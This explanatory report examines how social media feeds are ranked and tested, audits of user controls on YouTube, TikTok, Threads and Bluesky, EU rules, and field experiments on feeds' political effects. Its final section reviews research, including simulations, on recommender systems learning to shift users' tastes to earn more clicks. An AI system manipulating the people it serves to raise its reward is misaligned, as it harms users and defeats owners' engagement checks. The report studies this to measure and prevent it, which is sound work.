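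The same distinction explains why two studies of the 2021 policy seem to conflict. Zaman and colleagues found that the policy reduced the number of political posts by only about half a percent, and concluded that its effect on users was probably negligible. Talaga and colleagues measured a large drop in reactions, which suggests the effect was not negligible. Pages could publish almost as much about politics as before while Facebook showed it to far fewer people.

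Facebook cut the 2018 reshare weight in 2020, but by then publishers had had two years to learn what the old weights rewarded, and that was harder to undo than the weights were to change.

### Why a proxy stops working

Facebook could not directly measure whether an interaction was meaningful, so it used comments and reshares as a proxy. The Knight First Amendment Institute paper describes this as normal practice. Companies say they want to show users posts that interest them, but most predict clicks, comments or time spent instead of asking users about each post.

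A proxy can work well until the owner starts rewarding it. Suppose 100 posts on a small network attract long comment threads, of which 80 are conversations between friends and 20 are arguments under publishers' posts. Comments are then a fairly good guide to friendly conversation. The owner gives comments a large weight in the ranking, and publishers respond with 80 more posts that start arguments. Long threads rise from 100 to 180, which looks like a success, but friendly conversations stay at 80, so their share of long threads falls from 80% to 44%.

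In this example, the supply of posts has changed, and with it the relationship between comments and what the owner wanted. Economists call this Goodhart's law: a measure tends to lose its value as a guide once people are rewarded for raising it. This can happen even if the model predicts comments perfectly. A better model could make the problem worse, because it would find the most argumentative posts more reliably.

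Replacing the proxy helps only if the new one is harder to satisfy without serving the goal. In 2012 YouTube began to use watch time in its recommendations, reasoning that people spend longer on videos they value. Views immediately fell by 20%, and the company accepted the loss. It later acknowledged that not all watch time is equal, since people may stay up late watching videos they regret.

In 2023 Facebook moved towards using surveys to judge what people find worth their time. Surveys come closer to measuring this, but users answer too few to cover every post. Facebook therefore has to predict most of the answers, and publishers can learn which kinds of post get favourable predictions.

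Some ranking changes give people more reason than others to change what they post. Musk's boost depended on who had written a tweet, so nobody else could gain from it by writing differently. Facebook's 2018 weights applied to any post that could attract comments, so every publisher on the platform had a reason to seek them.

### What an A/B test can measure

Owners usually test a change with an A/B test, the random comparison described earlier. Because chance decides who gets which version, the two groups should be alike on average, and both live through the same elections and holidays. If the test group then spends 1% less time on the app, and the groups are large enough, the new ranking is very probably the reason. Without randomisation, the studies of American news and Italian politicians had to separate the effect of ranking from everything else that happened in those years.

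Knott and colleagues concluded that the best methods for studying the effects of recommender systems are the ones companies use themselves, and that outsiders cannot run them. These methods give an owner considerable control over average outcomes, because it can test many sets of ranking weights, measure how each affects time spent or survey answers, and keep the one it prefers. Facebook relied on such tests when it reduced political content.

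An average can hide a loss among a minority of users. If a change leads 90% of users to spend two more minutes a day on the app and the other 10% to spend ten fewer, the average rises by 0.8 minutes. The company can detect the decline only if it breaks down the results in a way that separates those 10% from everyone else.

An ordinary test also misses most adaptation by publishers. Suppose a publisher gets a million views a day, and a new ranking halves its views among the 1% of users in the test. It loses about 5,000 views, or 0.5%, which is too little to notice. When the company applies the ranking to everyone, the publisher loses half its audience and has good reason to change what it posts. The test measured how users responded to the new ranking before publishers made such changes.

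A longer test solves only part of this problem. A company can keep a small group on the old ranking for a year and see whether other people's habits gradually diverge from theirs. But if publishers change their posts during that year, both groups see the changed posts, so comparing them doesn't reveal the effect. Narayanan identified this weakness in testing for harm to elections and newspapers.

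An owner could test how publishers respond to a new ranking by introducing it across a whole country and comparing that country with similar ones that keep the old version. Publishers who mainly serve that country would then have a reason to adapt. The comparison would be less precise, because a few countries are much harder to match than millions of randomly assigned users, and events such as an election could still distort it.

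Talaga and colleagues found no immediate, statistically clear drop in reactions to individual news posts when Facebook began its policy in early 2021. The first clear drop came around April 2022. They argue that short studies of a single change can miss effects that emerge as publishers adapt and the company introduces a policy in stages.

Long studies have the opposite weakness of mixing in the effects of other changes. Zaman and colleagues, for example, also examined a 2016 update that favoured friends and family. The proportion of political posts did not rise significantly in the first two years, but after four years it was 9.1% higher than predicted. By then the 2018 change had been in force for more than two years, so it may account for much of the increase.

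This problem became especially severe for outsiders in 2026, when X published a new ranking system and later revised its weights. Bekavac and Mayer list several of Musk's announcements about the recommender system. In separate announcements, he promised updates every 24 to 48 hours, described a model with ten times as many parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and said that a lightweight version of Grok would replace the algorithm. These announcements describe changes to the system but not their effects on the feed. If X replaces a model and changes the ranking weights in the same week, an outsider who compares posts before and after cannot tell which change caused a difference. X could find out by testing each change on a separate random group of users, although it would still have to wait to see how the people who write the posts respond.

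## What users can change in their feeds

The large platforms do not let users set the objective weights. Users can change the information the ranking uses or switch to a different ranking, but only through the buttons and menus the platform provides. A control's effect depends partly on where in the pipeline it acts. A filter keeps a post out of the feed altogether, while pressing a button may only slightly alter a prediction that is also based on years of the user's views and likes.

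### Where each control acts

Companies seldom publish what a control does inside the system, so the middle column of this table is partly inferred from their descriptions and from X's code.

| Control | What it changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Button on a post | Adds an event to the history from which a model predicts what the user will like, or sets a filter | "Not interested", "Don't recommend channel" |
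| Topic or keyword list | Raises or lowers posts with a given label, or filters them out | TikTok's Manage Topics |
| Reset | Clears the history | Instagram's recommendations reset |
| Friends or following feed | Limits the candidate posts, and may order them by time | Facebook's Friends tab |
| Third-party feed | Replaces the owner's ranking with someone else's | Custom feeds on Bluesky |
| Written request | Adds a term to the score, or creates rules that the user can edit | Threads' Dear Algo |

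TikTok's Manage Topics, introduced in 2024, has sliders for subjects such as sports, travel and humour. In 2025 the company added keyword filters that also catch synonyms, so blocking "remodeling" also blocks "renovation", according to Ammon News' *Social media’s next evolution* (2026). Instagram's version, Your Algorithm, shows users the topics the system has linked with them and lets them ask for more or less of each. This makes the feed a little less opaque, because users can see some of what Instagram has inferred about them, though not how much each topic adds to a post's score.

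A topic slider is weaker than a filter because it reduces a subject without removing it entirely. In *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, Trattner (2026) notes that TikTok warns users of this limit in its topic controls. Trattner, who studies news recommender systems, also distinguishes a reset from a correction. After an Instagram reset, the system starts to personalise again from whatever the user does next. If someone resets her feed to escape dieting videos and then watches one, that video makes up most of her new history. To get rid of one interest and keep the others, she needs a control that removes only that interest and keeps it out.

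Separate feeds give users more control over what they see, but they don't change the main feed. Meta's *User Control* lists a Friends tab on Facebook, which shows updates from friends, and custom feeds on Threads for chosen topics or people. Users know roughly what can appear in each of these feeds.

### YouTube's feedback buttons

*Does this button work?*, an audit of YouTube by Mozilla, the organisation behind Firefox, is the best-known test of feedback buttons on real users. Between December 2021 and June 2022, 22,722 volunteers used a browser extension that randomly assigned them to one of six groups. For five of the groups, it added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube's videos. In four of those, clicking the button sent YouTube a dislike, a "Not interested", a "Don't recommend channel" or an instruction to remove the video from the watch history, depending on the group. In the fifth,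 a control group, the button did nothing. The sixth group had no button.

The researchers paired each rejected video with the videos that YouTube recommended afterwards and asked whether the two were too similar. According to Mozilla's *Quantitative study*, 24 research assistants judged about 44,000 pairs, and a model trained on their judgements assessed the rest of the 163 million. Compared with the control group, the four controls prevented these proportions of unwanted recommendations:

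| Control | Unwanted recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| Not interested | 11% |

The percentages come from pairs that the assistants judged, and Mozilla mostly gave them pairs with a wide range of predicted similarity. Close matches were much rarer among recommendations in general, and the model classed only about 2.3% of pairs in the control group as too similar. If the same reductions applied to that rate, 23 unwanted recommendations per thousand would fall to about 13 after "Don't recommend channel" and to about 20 after "Not interested".

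"Don't recommend channel" appears more effective when judged by whether it stops recommendations from the rejected video's channel. Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate* reports that this channel accounted for about 0.4% of later recommendations in the control group, compared with about 0.1% among people whose button sent this instruction. The option therefore stopped most recommendations from the channel, but not all. Some volunteers may have prompted more of them by watching the channel again, but Mozilla thought this unlikely to explain every case.

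YouTube told the New York Times that its controls "do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints", because doing so could create echo chambers, according to The Independent's *YouTube’s ‘dislike’ button has minimal impact on algorithm, researchers say*. The company added that Mozilla had not considered how its systems work. The objection has some force, because a single press does not reveal whether a person who rejects a video about the war in Ukraine dislikes the subject, the channel or the gruesome pictures. Mozilla concedes that one press need not suppress a whole topic permanently. But YouTube's reply does not dispute the figures. The button leaves almost nine in ten similar videos in place, so users will struggle to tell whether it does anything.

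Mozilla also surveyed 2,758 people about their attempts to control YouTube's recommendations. TechRadar's *Study suggests YouTube's dislike button isn't doing what you want* reports that 39.3% had noticed no change, 27.6% said the unwanted videos had stopped, and 23% had mixed results, often because the videos went away and then came back. The respondents were not a representative sample of YouTube's users.

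Mozilla compared recommendations made within a week of a rejection, within four weeks, and later, and found no significant change in how well the controls worked. The experiment therefore does not support the idea that the controls wear off. Unwanted recommendations became less common over time even in the control group. The videos that people saw "coming back" may have been among the many that the controls never stopped.

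### TikTok's "Not interested" button over time

The accounts in the TikTok audit by Kaplan and colleagues rejected every video on a topic and gave almost no other signals. Mozilla's volunteers used YouTube as they liked, and those who rejected any videos rejected about five each. The larger reduction on TikTok (84%, compared with 11% on YouTube) therefore doesn't show that TikTok's button is better.

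To compare two ways of behaving, the researchers needed accounts with the same history. They "cloned" an account by recording the messages the app sent to TikTok while the account watched and skipped videos, altering the messages so that they seemed to come from a new account, and resending them. To check the method, they made four clones of an account that had watched cooking videos and requested the next 200 videos for each without signalling that anyone had watched them. The clones' feeds had about as much cooking as the original account's, and far more than those of three accounts with no history.

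The main experiment had five runs each on cooking, fitness and sports betting. Every run had three phases, and each account scrolled through 200 videos per phase.

In the first phase, an account searched for a topic and watched 25 of the results. It then went through its For You feed, watching videos on the topic and skipping the rest. The researchers report that 89 of 200 videos were on topic for cooking, 89 for sports betting and 76 for fitness. An account that skipped every video got 17 on cooking and three each on fitness and sports betting.

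In the second phase, the researchers made four clones of that account. Two skipped everything, while the other two watched each video on the topic and then marked it "Not interested". Both methods made the topic appear less in all fifteen runs. In ten of them, pressing "Not interested" reduced it more than skipping did, by a statistically clear margin. In the other five, the two methods had similar results. The earlier cooking test was a separate, simpler experiment.

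The accounts that pressed the button to reject a video had watched it first, so TikTok received signs of both interest and disinterest in the same video. Videos on the topic still became less common. TikTok's system evidently doesn't treat watching as stronger evidence than a deliberate rejection when it receives both.

In the third phase, one account in each pair carried on as before, and the other began watching the topic again without rejecting it. The researchers counted a relapse when the account that had resumed watching saw significantly more of the topic than the other.

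| Topic | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not interested" |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

The statistical test was strict. If the account that carried on saw 10 videos on the topic, one that saw 20 would not have counted as a relapse, so the topic may have partly returned in some of the other runs. Five runs are also too few to establish that betting comes back less often than cooking. Fitness videos were as rare as betting videos in the unpersonalised feed, yet they came back in four runs out of five after skipping, so the small supply of betting videos may not make the topic less likely to return.

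Whether a relapse counts as lost control depends on what the person wants. The accounts watched every video on the topic that came up in their feeds, as someone who had changed her mind might do. In ten runs, an account pressed "Not interested" and then went back to watching, but the topic did not clearly recover within 200 videos. That would disappoint someone who wanted the topic back, but it would be a success for someone trying to give it up.

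Trattner would decide whether later behaviour can override a user's request based on what the user was promised. If she asks for a topic to stay out for a month, it should stay out for a month even if she reads an article about it in the meantime. Later behaviour can reasonably override a softer request to "show less". A button labelled "Not interested" doesn't specify how long the request lasts or how broadly to interpret the topic, so users and engineers can expect different things from it without either being wrong.

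Many complaints seem to come from people who press the button for a while, then stop pressing it but keep skipping the topic. No account in the experiment's third phase did this. Kaplan and colleagues showed that watching a rejected topic again can bring it back, but not whether it returns by itself.

### Asking for a feed in ordinary words

A written request can include the reason that a button press leaves out. The difficulty is fitting it into a system designed to predict clicks and watch time. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, propose adding the request to the ranking formula as one more signal:

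score = base score + w × v

The base score is the usual weighted sum of predicted actions. The number v is an estimate of how satisfied this user would be with this item, given what she has asked for, and w is the weight on her request.

A large language model could estimate v by reading the request alongside each item, but a platform with billions of posts can't afford to run one for every post each time somebody types a sentence. The method therefore does most of the work in advance:

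1. A language model writes sample requests of the kinds that users might make. In the experiments, which used films, these ranged from one-off wishes to lasting preferences and complicated combinations of conditions.
2. Another language model scores how well particular films fit particular requests. This produced 220,000 training examples.
3. Two smaller models learn to reproduce the scores. One turns the user and her request into an embedding, and the other does the same for a film. The two embeddings then give v in the same way that X's retrieval model matches viewers with posts.
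4. The system computes and stores the embeddings of all the films.
5. When a user types a request, the system computes one new embedding and compares it with the stored ones.

The last step is fast enough to affect which items become candidates. This is an advantage over using a language model to reorder an existing feed. If someone asks for long history videos and the candidate pool has none, reordering can't add any.

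In practice, Carroll and colleagues got better results by combining ranks instead of raw scores. They ranked all the films by predicted engagement and again by fit with the request, and took a weighted average of the two positions. With invented positions for three films, the calculation looks like this, and the film with the lowest number comes first:

| | Engagement rank | Request rank | w = 0.01 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.95 |
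|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film A | 1 | 900 | 10.0 | 450.5 | 855.1 |
| Film B | 400 | 5 | 396.1 | 202.5 | 24.8 |
| Film C | 50 | 60 | 50.1 | 55.0 | 59.5 |

The same request can get a user different films depending on w, the weight given to that request. When w is tiny, she gets film A, which fits her habits and ignores the request. At 0.5 she gets film C, a compromise, and at 0.95 she gets film B, which fits the request closely. Whoever sets w therefore decides how much her request affects what she sees. Carroll and colleagues expect the platform to set w, which it could tune with A/B tests, though they point out that it could give users a slider instead.

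They tested the method with 19 users of Letterboxd, a site for rating films, and report that it significantly increased people's sense of control and their satisfaction without reducing engagement. With so few people, the study could easily have missed a modest loss of engagement. It is also unclear how well the method would work on social media, where new posts arrive every second and many are harder to summarise than a film. Another limitation is that v is a language model's estimate of what fits a request. When asked for "movies with a green ogre", the system ranked two *Shrek* films first, followed by *Kung Fu Panda*.

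### Meta's new controls

Meta introduced a way for people on Threads, its text-based network, to ask for more or less of a topic by publishing a post addressed to "Dear Algo" (*Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature*, 2026). Meta's examples are asking for more posts during a live basketball game and fewer about a television series that the user hasn't caught up on. Other people can repost a request to apply it to their own feeds. The feature was available at first in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand, and a request lasted three days, according to Social Media Today's *Threads Expands Manual Algorithm Control Option*.

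In June 2026 Threads added Your Algo, which lets users make such requests privately and choose whether they last one, three or seven days, according to Ammon News. This addresses one of Trattner's complaints, since users know when a request will end. But someone who wants to avoid gambling would have to remember to renew the request at least once a week.

Facebook followed in October 2026 with Your algorithm, a page where users can add and manage topics for the main feed and Reels. When a user presses "Interested" or "Not interested" on a post, Facebook may also ask what they liked or disliked, and they can answer in their own words. Meta says that large language models interpret these answers and that recommendations change within the same session.

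Meta's announcement supports these claims with no experiment, and it gives no figures for how far an unwanted topic declines or how soon it returns. Meta says it combines the user's text with "everything we already understand about what you enjoy". If so, the request is one signal among many, as it is in CTRL-Rec, but Meta does not disclose its weight, so a user can't tell whether it is equivalent to a w of 0.01 or 0.95.

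Outsiders could test whether a written request has a lasting effect by using the cloning method from the TikTok audit. They would enter the request on only one of two matching accounts and compare the feeds for several weeks. Trattner recommends similar tests of whether an excluded topic returns before the agreed date and whether "show less" reduces a topic relative to a suitable baseline. Meta emphasises a quick response within the same session, which is the easiest effect for users to check themselves.

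### Feeds that users build

A user who builds her own feed can have much more control, but it takes more work. In *Pilot*, Goyal, Choi and Chandrasekharan (2025) studied how people handle this trade-off. They built a system, also called Pilot, for Bluesky, whose open interface lets outside developers fetch posts and serve feeds. The user chooses where posts come from, writes filters for keywords and authors, and can give matching posts a positive or negative weight. Pilot does not learn a hidden profile from what people watch or like. It scores each post using those weights and the post's age, with older posts scoring lower, and shows the user how it calculated the score.

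The researchers first gave this version to seven people recruited through university chat groups. The participants used filters for things they were certain about and weights for milder preferences. One liked filters because their effect was "binary", while another avoided them because they were afraid of missing something. Participants usually created filters against unwanted posts right after seeing one they disliked. Some could describe what they wanted in a sentence but couldn't find a keyword that captured it.

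Goyal and colleagues therefore added a language model that turns a sentence into proposed rules, which the user can review before accepting them. Unlike the model in CTRL-Rec, it does not score posts. If a request to Pilot produces a wrong rule, the user can find that rule and delete it. A CTRL-Rec user whose request is misinterpreted sees only some odd recommendations and has to guess how to rephrase it.

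Ten people then compared three versions of the expanded system, which all used the same ranking procedure and sources of posts. The simplest had only preference buttons on posts. The second added filters, written requests and a visible list of stored preferences. The third also had inferred topics, adjustable weights, explanations and a history of changes that users could undo.

Several participants found a simpler version with fewer controls more demanding to use. Seven found that the system had wrongly inferred why they reacted to a post. Participants' trust depended more on seeing an instruction take effect and being able to correct it than on how much they could express. When all the controls were available, they tended to set a broad direction first, refine it with buttons as they read, and use filters to remove content. They opened the list of stored preferences later, when something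 needed fixing.

Users had to keep maintaining their feeds after setting them up. Goyal and colleagues use the term "preference debt" for rules that people create with a quick tap and later have to clean up because the rules no longer match what they want. A learned model spares users this chore by updating itself from their behaviour, but the same updating can override a preference they meant to be permanent. These findings come from small groups in short sessions, so they are better evidence of what problems people run into than of how common those problems are.

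Another Bluesky feed, MySky, is open to anyone with an account on the network. DiResta and Kramer (2026), in *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand*, describe it as a tool that lets users see inside their own feeds and change them. Renée DiResta of Georgetown University developed it with Jonathan Stray of the University of California, Berkeley. Users still depend on someone else's software, but they can switch to another feed if they dislike it, without leaving the network or losing the accounts they follow. Facebook and TikTok users have no comparable choice of outside rankings for their main feeds.

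### Why weak controls persist

Few people use the controls they have. Carroll and colleagues cite research that found this, and Mozilla's data support it. Only 6,147 of Mozilla's volunteers rejected a video. Mozilla randomly assigned about a sixth of the volunteers to a group without a button, so roughly a third of those who had one used it, even though they had all chosen to install a tool for controlling YouTube.

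Part of the reason is that YouTube's own controls take at least two clicks from a recommendation, while Mozilla's button took one. People with the extra button gave feedback about 80 times per 1,000 videos watched, compared with 37 for people without it. This difference was not statistically significant because the numbers varied so much between individuals. When Mozilla excluded the heaviest users of the controls, the difference was significant, and the rate was still more than twice as high with the button (50 compared with 23). The button did not measurably reduce how much people watched.

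A company has little reason to improve a control that few people use. Suppose 2% of users find a control that makes them spend 10% less time on the app. Total time falls by 0.2%, which the company can easily accept. If the company made the control so prominent that half of all users adopted it, total time would fall by 5%. When advertising revenue follows time spent, the company would lose much more revenue by making the control popular than by leaving it obscure.

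Social Media Today suggests that Threads requests expire because Meta would presumably prefer people to rely on its recommendations. In this view, controls mainly reassure people, who want to know that they could change their feeds but rarely do. The article offers no data for this. It also mentions a more innocent motive for a time limit, that users might spoil their feeds with badly chosen requests and stop opening the app.

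User controls don't always conflict with revenue. Somebody who asks for more baseball may spend longer on the app, and Ammon News describes the new tools as a way for platforms to boost engagement. The conflict is sharpest when a user asks for less of something she reliably watches. Economists would say that her stated preference (what she asks for) differs from her revealed preference (what she chooses). A company that judges its ranking by watch time will record a loss when it follows her request, even if she likes the result.

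Platforms cannot tell from behaviour alone which preference to follow. Trattner points out that people finish a video because they enjoy it, are frightened by it or are checking whether it is true. Platforms also use surveys and feedback buttons, but Carroll and colleagues note that the data are too sparse to have much influence. A control may therefore remain weak even if nobody decided to weaken it. Mozilla concluded that YouTube was not very interested in what its users wanted, but the experiment measured the effect of the buttons and could not show the company's motives.

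People may use controls more when they can see the result. In a study by Slokom and Bellogin (2026), 22 people used a film recommender for 53 days and could switch between a ranking based on their tastes and a more varied one. They changed settings 248 times, or about 11 times each. They clicked on 65.4% of the personalised recommendations and 62.1% of the varied ones, which the paper, *Beyond Centralization*, interprets as a preference for personalisation. With only 1,867 recommendations, however, a gap of that size could easily be chance. Clicks are also a revealed preference, and someone might deliberately choose variety but still click less often on the varied recommendations.

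### What European law requires

Competition has given owners little reason to strengthen controls, but the law can require them to offer some. The EU's Digital Services Act does this mainly by letting users opt out of personalised ranking. As Trattner summarises it, Article 38 requires very large platforms and search engines to offer, for each recommender system, at least one option that does not rely on profiling, which roughly means using personal data to predict what someone will respond to. Article 27 requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems and how users can influence them. If a platform offers several ways of ordering posts, it must make the choice directly accessible to users.

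An option without profiling may not be neutral, because the platform still has to decide whether to put, for example, the newest or the most popular posts first. A user who turns profiling off also loses the recommendations she liked. Trattner's example is a reader who wants to keep her local newspaper but see fewer disaster videos. Article 38 entitles her to a feed that ignores her history, but she wants to correct one conclusion the system has drawn from it. Neither article gives adults a general right to reset a feed.

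European guidance sets stricter standards for children's feeds. In guidelines published in 2025, the European Commission recommended that platforms let minors reset their feeds completely and permanently, and that they give minors' feedback a swift, direct and lasting effect. The guidelines are voluntary, but the Commission takes them into account when it assesses whether platforms are meeting their duty to protect minors. A "Not interested" button whose effect fades when a teenager watches similar videos again would be hard to reconcile with these recommendations.

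Trattner wants similar protection for everyone. He proposes that an explicit pause or removal last for its stated time unless the user deliberately changes it. He also proposes that people be able to suspend one inferred interest and keep the rest, and that platforms explain what they will show instead. The Commission is preparing a Digital Fairness Act that may cover unfair personalisation, and he sees it as a chance to write such duties into law. These duties would help only people who open the settings, so he argues that platforms also need safe defaults for everyone else.

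## Whether feeds change the preferences they respond to

The controls in the previous section are based on the assumption that the user knows what she wants and that the hard part is getting the feed to follow. Russell's claim that feeds learn to change their users challenges that assumption. If a feed changes what she wants, her clicks and requests will change too, and neither she nor the owner will see a conflict.

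### Russell's argument

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) restate the argument in terms of reinforcement learning, a method in which software learns by trial and error which sequence of actions earns the most reward. It has four premises:

1. The owner rewards the system for clicks, or some other sign of engagement, added up over time.
2. What the system shows a person affects what she clicks on later.
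3. Some tastes produce more clicks than others.
4. The system can learn the connection between what it shows now and the clicks it receives later.

If all four hold, the system can get more reward by shifting people's tastes towards those that produce the most clicks, and a capable enough learner will tend to find this strategy. This can happen without anyone intending it and without the software having any concept of a preference.

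Russell's explanation for the third premise is that predictable people are easier to serve. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022), which Russell co-wrote, offers two others, that more content may be available for some tastes and that people with strong preferences may engage more than people with mild ones.

The argument matters for control because owners use clicks to check whether a feed is serving people well, and a feed that has changed people's tastes can get more clicks while serving their original tastes badly. Carroll and colleagues point out that a system could completely overwrite someone's preferences and still score well on engagement. The user's buttons have the same weakness, since a person who has acquired a taste for angry politics has less reason to mark it "Not interested".

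### An example with two clicks

Suppose a feed shows a user two posts in a row, each either local news or partisan politics. In this invented example, she starts with a 0.50 probability of clicking on local news and a 0.40 probability of clicking on a partisan post. Seeing one partisan post raises her probability of clicking on another to 0.70, while seeing local news leaves her tastes unchanged.

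| First post | Second post | Expected clicks | Expected clicks by her original tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local news | Local news | 0.50 + 0.50 = 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Local news | Partisan | 0.50 + 0.40 = 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Partisan | Local news | 0.40 + 0.50 = 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Partisan | Partisan | 0.40 + 0.70 = 1.10 | 0.80 |

A recommender that maximises only the next click compares 0.50 with 0.40 and shows local news, then does the same the next time. The 0.70 never enters its calculation, so it has no incentive to change her tastes.

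A recommender that maximises clicks over both steps shows partisan posts twice, because it loses 0.10 of a click on the first post but gains 0.20 on the second. Of the four sequences, this one is the worst by her original tastes.

Engineers usually design such systems to weight later rewards less than immediate ones. If the second click is worth γ times the first, two partisan posts have the higher expected reward when 0.40 + 0.70γ is greater than 0.50 + 0.50γ, that is, when γ is above 0.5. The incentive therefore depends on γ, which the owner chooses.

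A recommender that maximizes only the probability of the next click has no incentive to change a user's tastes, but it can still change them. If the user had started with a 0.55 probability of clicking on partisan posts, the recommender would have shown her one immediately and strengthened her taste for them.

### What the simulations assumed

Researchers have used simulated users to test whether learning systems find such strategies. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) asked whether a system designed to ignore the future does so. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that an algorithm causes in the data it later receives, such as a change in its users' interests.

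In one test, the software played a repeated game against its own previous move. Defecting gained it half a point in the current round, but cooperating gained it a full point in the next. Software that counts only the current round should defect, and the ordinary learning algorithm did. The researchers then added an outer loop of selection, which trained many copies in parallel and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. With large populations, the software often learned to cooperate. Q-learning, another common method, mostly cooperated in three of five runs without any outer loop, even though the researchers had set it to ignore future rewards.

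Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news feed in which showing users an article always increased their interest in its topic, and users used the service less if the top article did not interest them. Adding the outer loop made the system's predictions more accurate, but it also made users' interests shift more and the mix of remaining users change faster. The researchers stress that they built these shifts into the simulation. The experiment shows that the training method can affect the size of the shifts, but not that the shifts happen on real platforms.

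A company's A/B tests may act as a similar outer loop. If it runs several rankings for weeks and keeps the one with the most engagement, it selects for later results even if each ranking is optimized only for the next click. The resemblance is loose because companies can compare only a limited number of versions on real users, and the software in the game test cooperated less often with fewer copies and longer gaps between selections.

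Carroll and colleagues compared the two kinds of recommender from the example. They represented tastes as directions on a circle and started all users near the same point. They made users' choices less random in two other regions, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving users there. They also assumed that users tend to adopt tastes that are convenient given what they expect to see.

| Recommender | Engagement | Engagement by users' original tastes |
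|---|---|---|
| Next step only | 5.71 | 1.99 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 |
| Long horizon with a penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 |

The long-horizon recommender got more engagement and moved users far from their original tastes. The next-step recommender moved them in the same direction, but less. In the last version, Carroll and colleagues added a penalty for shifting users away from their original tastes, and from the tastes they would have developed under random recommendations. This largely prevented the unwanted shift. They describe the loss of engagement as slight, but it was about 30% compared with the unpenalised version.

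Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated five users with different political leanings. Each received 30 recommendations from left-wing, centrist or right-wing sources. The researchers assumed that seeing a post from the opposing side makes a person more likely to click on posts from their own side. A Q-learning system first tested what each user liked, then showed left-wing users mostly right-wing posts and right-wing users mostly left-wing ones, and finally switched to the posts those users had become more likely to click on. It did not use this strategy on the centrist, whose tastes it could not change.

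This strategy earned a similar number of clicks to a crude alternative that recommended at random for the first third of the session and then kept to whichever source had done best. The assumption about opposing views is uncertain. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) cites one field experiment in which more content from the other party increased polarization and another in which it reduced polarization.

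### Whether real feeds look ahead

In all these simulations, the researchers assumed that some tastes produce more reward. It is also uncertain whether real feeds learn from what happens later.

X's published formula scores a post by the predicted reactions to it, so it is closer to the next-click recommender. The formula gives weight to a predicted follow, which is valuable mainly because of what the user does afterwards. But X's engineers set that weight, and the ranking model does not learn it from the user's later behaviour.

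Other platforms may use systems that optimize for longer-term results. Carroll and colleagues cite work by YouTube, Meta and others on reinforcement learning for recommendations, and say that it has led to significant gains in practice. Kasirzadeh and Evans say that Facebook has begun to use such systems, though one of the two Facebook papers they cite is about how often to deliver a product, not which post to rank first. Neither Carroll and colleagues nor Kasirzadeh and Evans establish which method ranks the main feeds today. Even if a feed does use reinforcement learning, that would not show that it is rewarded for changing users' tastes, because a system that counts clicks over an hour can gain little from a change that takes months.

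Kasirzadeh and Evans propose a test for whether a system exploits its influence on users. They compare it with a system trained the same way in a world where recommendations don't affect preferences. If the two would make different recommendations in at least one situation, the first system exploits its influence. Its owner could approximate that world with simulated users. Outside researchers have used field experiments to test the simpler question of whether feeds change people's views at all.

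### Turning the ranking off

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments with Meta during the 2020 US election and reported it in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023). For about three months, they showed some Facebook and Instagram users the newest posts first and compared them with users who kept the normal ranking. The news report *Social media use falls if algorithm-based feeds removed, study finds* (2023) gives the number of volunteers as around 40,000.

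People with the chronological feed spent substantially less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, but on Facebook they saw less uncivil content and more content from moderate friends. The researchers detected no effect on political attitudes or polarization. Andy Guess told the Niskanen Center, a think tank, that companion experiments also found no change in attitudes when people saw fewer reshared posts or less content from people who agreed with them.

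The null result is informative because the sample was large enough that the experiment could probably have detected a very small average effect, about 0.03 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary.) But the changes in content might have had opposite effects that cancelled out. Like the A/B tests described earlier, the experiment could also have missed effects that spread from one group to the other, a weakness that Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues (2024) point out in *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours*.

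### Turning the ranking on

Most people in the Meta experiment had presumably used the ranked feed for years. If a feed affects people mainly when they first use it, an experiment that turns it off later may miss the effect. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) could test this in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm* because X lets users choose between a ranked and a chronological feed. In summer 2023, they paid 4,965 American users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks. At the start, 1,206 of them were using the chronological feed and 3,759 the ranked one.

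Turning on the ranking moved opinions in a conservative direction among people who had been using the chronological feed. Of those who were switched, 25.2% thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. A combined measure of views on policy and current events moved by 0.12 standard deviations, enough to make a person in the middle of the range more conservative than about 55% of people. Engagement rose by 0.14 standard deviations. Party loyalty and affective polarization (hostility towards the other party) did not measurably change. The University of St.Gallen suggests that deep political identities may take longer to shift than views on current issues.

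Turning the ranking off had no comparable effect. An equal and opposite effect would have changed the combined measure by about −0.12, but the estimated change was 0.017, which could easily be chance. This agrees with the Meta result, but it doesn't quite show that the effect is irreversible. No participant had the ranking turned on and then off, so the comparison is between two groups who had made different choices before the study. Adjusting for age, education and other recorded characteristics didn't explain the difference, but Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that the groups may have differed in personality or other unmeasured ways.

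The accounts people follow offer a plausible explanation. The ranked feed showed more posts by political activists than the chronological feed did, and fewer than half as many by news organisations. Among participants who let the researchers see whom they followed, turning the ranking on raised the likelihood of following conservative activists by 0.18 standard deviations. Their chronological feeds would then have contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched, although this estimate comes from a small group. Turning the ranking off did not make people unfollow anyone.

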